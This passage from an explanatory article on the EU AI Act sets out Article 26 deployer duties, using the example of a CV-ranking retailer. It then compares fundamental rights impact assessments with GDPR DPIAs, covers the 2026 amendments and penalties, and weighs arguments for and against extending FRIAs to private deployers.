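Shortening explains more than any of these. The Council had negotiated the limits itself, and A&O Shearman sets them out in the same article that opens with the broad claim, so neither can have been working from an old draft or an unread heading. Taylor Wessing's mistake looks similar. Point 5(b) mentions fraud detection only to exclude it, and a summary that drops the words "with the exception of" makes fraud detection an example of what the point covers. Article 27 is easy to misstate in this way because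 its conditions come after the general term. Recital 96, on the European Commission's site, begins its description of who must act with "deployers of high-risk AI systems that are bodies governed by public law". Cutting the text before "that are" leaves "deployers of high-risk AI systems", the phrase the Council used in December 2023.

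## What other deployers must do, and whether the duty should be wider

A private clothing retailer that ranks CVs with AI doesn't have to do a FRIA, but it still has duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, which applies to every deployer of a high-risk system, public or private. For listed uses, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, the same day as Article 27, and the exemption for older, unchanged systems applies to them too.

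### What Article 26 requires of the retailer

The retailer must use the software according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions describe the ranking as an aid to a recruiter, the retailer cannot let the software reject people on its own. The retailer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so it could not rely on a junior assistant who isn't allowed to overrule the ranking.

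The retailer must make sure the data it feeds into the system is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as it controls that data. It has little control over the CVs it receives and passes on. If it gives the software profiles of its best current staff as a benchmark, it has much more control over that data and should check whether, say, nearly all of those staff are men.

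The retailer must monitor the system once it is running. If the retailer has reason to think the system, used as instructed, could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A retailer that discovers its software has unlawfully given women lower scores would therefore probably have to report it, even though it never had to consider that risk in a FRIA.

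The retailer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, unless another law sets a different period. It must also cooperate with the authorities.

The retailer must also tell applicants about the software, because Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. If the retailer uses the software on its own staff too, for example to choose whom to promote, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it starts. National law may go further, because Article 2(11) lets Member States protect workers more strongly.

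A rejected applicant may also have a right to an explanation. Article 86, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed system and the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. It excludes critical infrastructure systems and does not distinguish between public and private deployers.

A city council with the same software would have all these duties and would also have to do an FRIA. Public authorities must also comply with the Act's registration rules, and may not use a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the EU database. Banks, however, satisfy the monitoring duty simply by following the internal governance rules of EU financial services law.

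The retailer could also take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A retailer that ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot instead of specialist software may well be changing the chatbot's purpose in this way. It would then have the much heavier duties in Article 16. The chatbot's maker would not have to help if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

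Deployers with no high-risk system still have a duty under Article 4, which concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. When it took effect in February 2025, the article required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures that support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. The duty applies, for example, to a travel agency that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot.

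### The DPIA and the provider's assessment

The GDPR already applies to the retailer. Its Article 35(3) requires a DPIA for, among other cases, systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects on them. Ranking job applicants fits that description closely if the ranking determines who gets an interview. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, the retailer will also have to use the provider's information about the system when it does its DPIA.

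Article 9 also requires providers to manage the risks that their high-risk systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, whoever the customers are. Mantelero regards this as a form of fundamental rights assessment, but notes that Article 9(3) limits it to risks the provider can reduce through the system's design or technical information. A provider cannot foresee every setting in which its system will be used. Mantelero gives the example of a decision-support system that works under normal conditions but becomes riskier in a humanitarian emergency, when everyone involved is under stress.

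A FRIA is supposed to deal with the setting, and so to some extent is a DPIA. They differ mainly in what triggers them and in which harms they cover:

| | FRIA | DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered deployer's first use of a listed high-risk system | Processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk |
| Must the case involve AI? | Yes | No |
| Must it involve personal data? | No | Yes |
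| Harms covered | Harm to any fundamental right from the use of the system | Harm to people's rights and freedoms from the processing of their data |
| Who is told | The market surveillance authority, in every case unless exempt | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains despite the planned safeguards |

A thorough DPIA should in theory cover much of the same ground, since it should consider every right that the data processing affects. But Mantelero finds that DPIAs in practice pay minimal attention to rights other than data protection. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, reaches a similar view in a joint paper with Amnesty International, ECNL and others. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), most organisations concentrate on data security, and some harms come from the automation itself or from data that isn't personal. For example, a welfare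 office could handle applicants' data flawlessly and still leave some waiting for months because of how its software orders their cases.

### The July 2026 amendments to Article 27

The amendments did not change which deployers must do an FRIA, but they changed the rules for those that must also do a DPIA. The original Article 27(4) applied where a DPIA already met some of the obligations in Article 27, and it required the FRIA to "complement" that DPIA without specifying how. The current version lets the deployer cross-reference the DPIA in its FRIA or copy in the relevant parts. Article 27(5) now requires the AI Office's template to allow for this where relevant.

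The deployer may take these shortcuts "when conducting the fundamental rights impact assessment", so it still has to do one. A city council could refer to its DPIA for a description of how it handles applications and whose data it processes. If the DPIA doesn't cover how the software might disadvantage people who took years off to care for children, or what the council will do if that happens, the FRIA must cover them.

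ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that some industry actors proposed removing the duty during the negotiations, and that there was also a risk that DPIAs would in effect replace FRIAs. ECNL welcomes the outcome and had recommended cross-references in its guide to FRIAs. EDRi also reports industry pressure to "remove or replace" FRIAs. Neither group names the companies or associations involved, and both were campaigning to keep the duty, so their accounts come from one side of the dispute.

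EDRi is more worried than ECNL about what remains. It accepts cross-references where the DPIA really covers the same issue, but fears that deployers will say their DPIA covers everything and never do the FRIA properly, or at all. Article 27 does not support that practice. Whether anyone notices it will depend on how carefully the authorities read the forms and whether the template makes deployers answer each of the six elements separately. EDRi's paper also welcomes the survival of FRIAs "for deployers of high-risk AI systems", which is the second version of the claim.

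### Penalties

The retailer can be fined under Article 99(4) for breaching its Article 26 duties, but a council cannot be fined under it for failing to do a FRIA. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows that legislators added some Article 25 duties to the list of breaches in July 2026, but not the FRIA.

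A deployer that skips a required FRIA breaks the law, but the penalty depends on national rules and may vary by country. Article 99(1) requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and allows warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. Each state also decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, which are many of the deployers that must do FRIAs. A council that ignores Article 27 might therefore face no fine in some countries.

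Some large technology companies are an exception. The AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises certain systems, including those built into very large online platforms. Under the new Article 75c, it can impose fines at the €15 million or 3% level for any infringement, even of provisions that Article 99(4) doesn't list. Its power extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same corporate group. A very large online marketplace that built its own credit scoring into its platform could therefore face such a fine for skipping a FRIA, while a small lender that bought its scoring software from another firm could not.

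Any deployer that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. That would include false statements about a FRIA.

### Should more deployers have to do a FRIA?

Mantelero considers the narrow scope "less satisfactory" for protecting fundamental rights. He also sees an imbalance, because providers must assess how every high-risk system they sell affects fundamental rights, but only some deployers of those systems must do the same.

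His argument rests on a general principle of risk management, that responsibility should follow the power to control a risk. The provider controls the design, and the deployer controls how people use the system and on whom. Only the deployer can see some dangers, such as the particular vulnerabilities of the people affected. This applies to a retailer as much as to a council. For example, the provider of the CV software cannot know that the retailer's recruiters never look below the top twenty names.

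The narrow scope also limits what outsiders can find out. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body investigating discrimination can ask the market surveillance authority for documents made under the Act, and the authority can get them from the deployer. Those documents will include the FRIA if the investigation is into the council's hiring, but if it is into the retailer's, they may include logs but no FRIA.

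The argument for exempting private deployers is harder to find in its supporters' own words. Mantelero attributes the thin content of Article 27 to a "mistaken attempt to reduce the burden on deployers", but he is a critic describing his opponents' motive. The legislators argued for lighter burdens in the recitals of the 2026 Omnibus. In recital 6, they call for proportionality towards smaller companies. In recital 8, on AI literacy, they argue that a strict duty would not suit every kind of provider and deployer and would add to costs, particularly for smaller firms. They do not apply this reasoning to FRIAs in any of the recitals, or explain there why Article 27 covers the deployers it does.

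There are reasons not to extend the duty to the retailer, though. It may already have to do a DPIA, it must follow Article 26, and its provider has assessed the software. Another document would take time, and a small shop that uses standard software as instructed might have little to add to the provider's assessment. Mantelero himself accepts that deployers can manage risk only if the provider gives them enough information and they can adapt the system.

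Much of the disagreement is about whether a FRIA would catch harms that the retailer's other duties miss. If Mantelero and EDRi are right about DPIAs, it could, because the typical DPIA hardly looks at discrimination. But their evidence also suggests that many DPIAs are narrow even though they are compulsory, so a company that does a poor DPIA might do an equally poor FRIA. The burdens are uncertain too. EDRi complains that the Commission proposed the Omnibus without a robust impact assessment, so the debate about burdens went ahead with little evidence.

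The argument that a wider duty would be too burdensome is reasonable for small firms but much weaker for large ones. However, the duty in Article 27 does not depend on size. A village council that ranks a dozen applicants must do a FRIA, while a multinational retailer that ranks a million need not. If the aim was to spare those least able to bear the burden, a threshold based on size or on the number of people affected would have worked better.

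Widening the duty to more kinds of deployers would take a new law. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, which would give public bodies and private providers of public services more systems to assess. But the Act gives the Commission no power to change which deployers Article 27 covers.

### Voluntary assessments

The retailer can still do a FRIA voluntarily. Mantelero argues that the narrow scope allows wider use, based on the general obligation to protect fundamental rights in EU and national law, and he designed his own model to also cover cases beyond Article 27. The retailer could adapt the AI Office's template once it is final, or add a section on other rights to its DPIA. It would not have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

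Advice on doing a FRIA well often goes further than the law, even for deployers that Article 27 covers. Mantelero recommends starting when the deployer first plans to use a system and repeating the assessment whenever its use changes. Article 27 requires only that the deployer finish before first use and update what is out of date. Mantelero and EDRi also raise matters that Article 27 does not mention. Mantelero wants experts in fundamental rights to make the judgements, and criticises the Act for neglecting the participation of affected people. EDRi would have deployers examine power imbalances and working conditions.

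Mantelero believes that Article 27 implicitly requires attention to vulnerable groups and a plan to reduce the risks, because no serious assessment could do without them. The text requires the deployer to describe what it will do if harm occurs, which is not quite the same as a plan to prevent harm. Following his reading is the safer choice for a deployer, but the courts have yet to consider it.

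The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A research team that uses Mantelero's 2026 advisory note to do a FRIA for such a system does so voluntarily, unless its funder requires one.

A voluntary FRIA could help the retailer prepare for its legal duties, since doing one would mean working out who oversees the software and what could go wrong. The retailer would still have to meet all of these duties, including telling applicants about the software, keeping the logs and, where the GDPR requires it, doing a DPIA.
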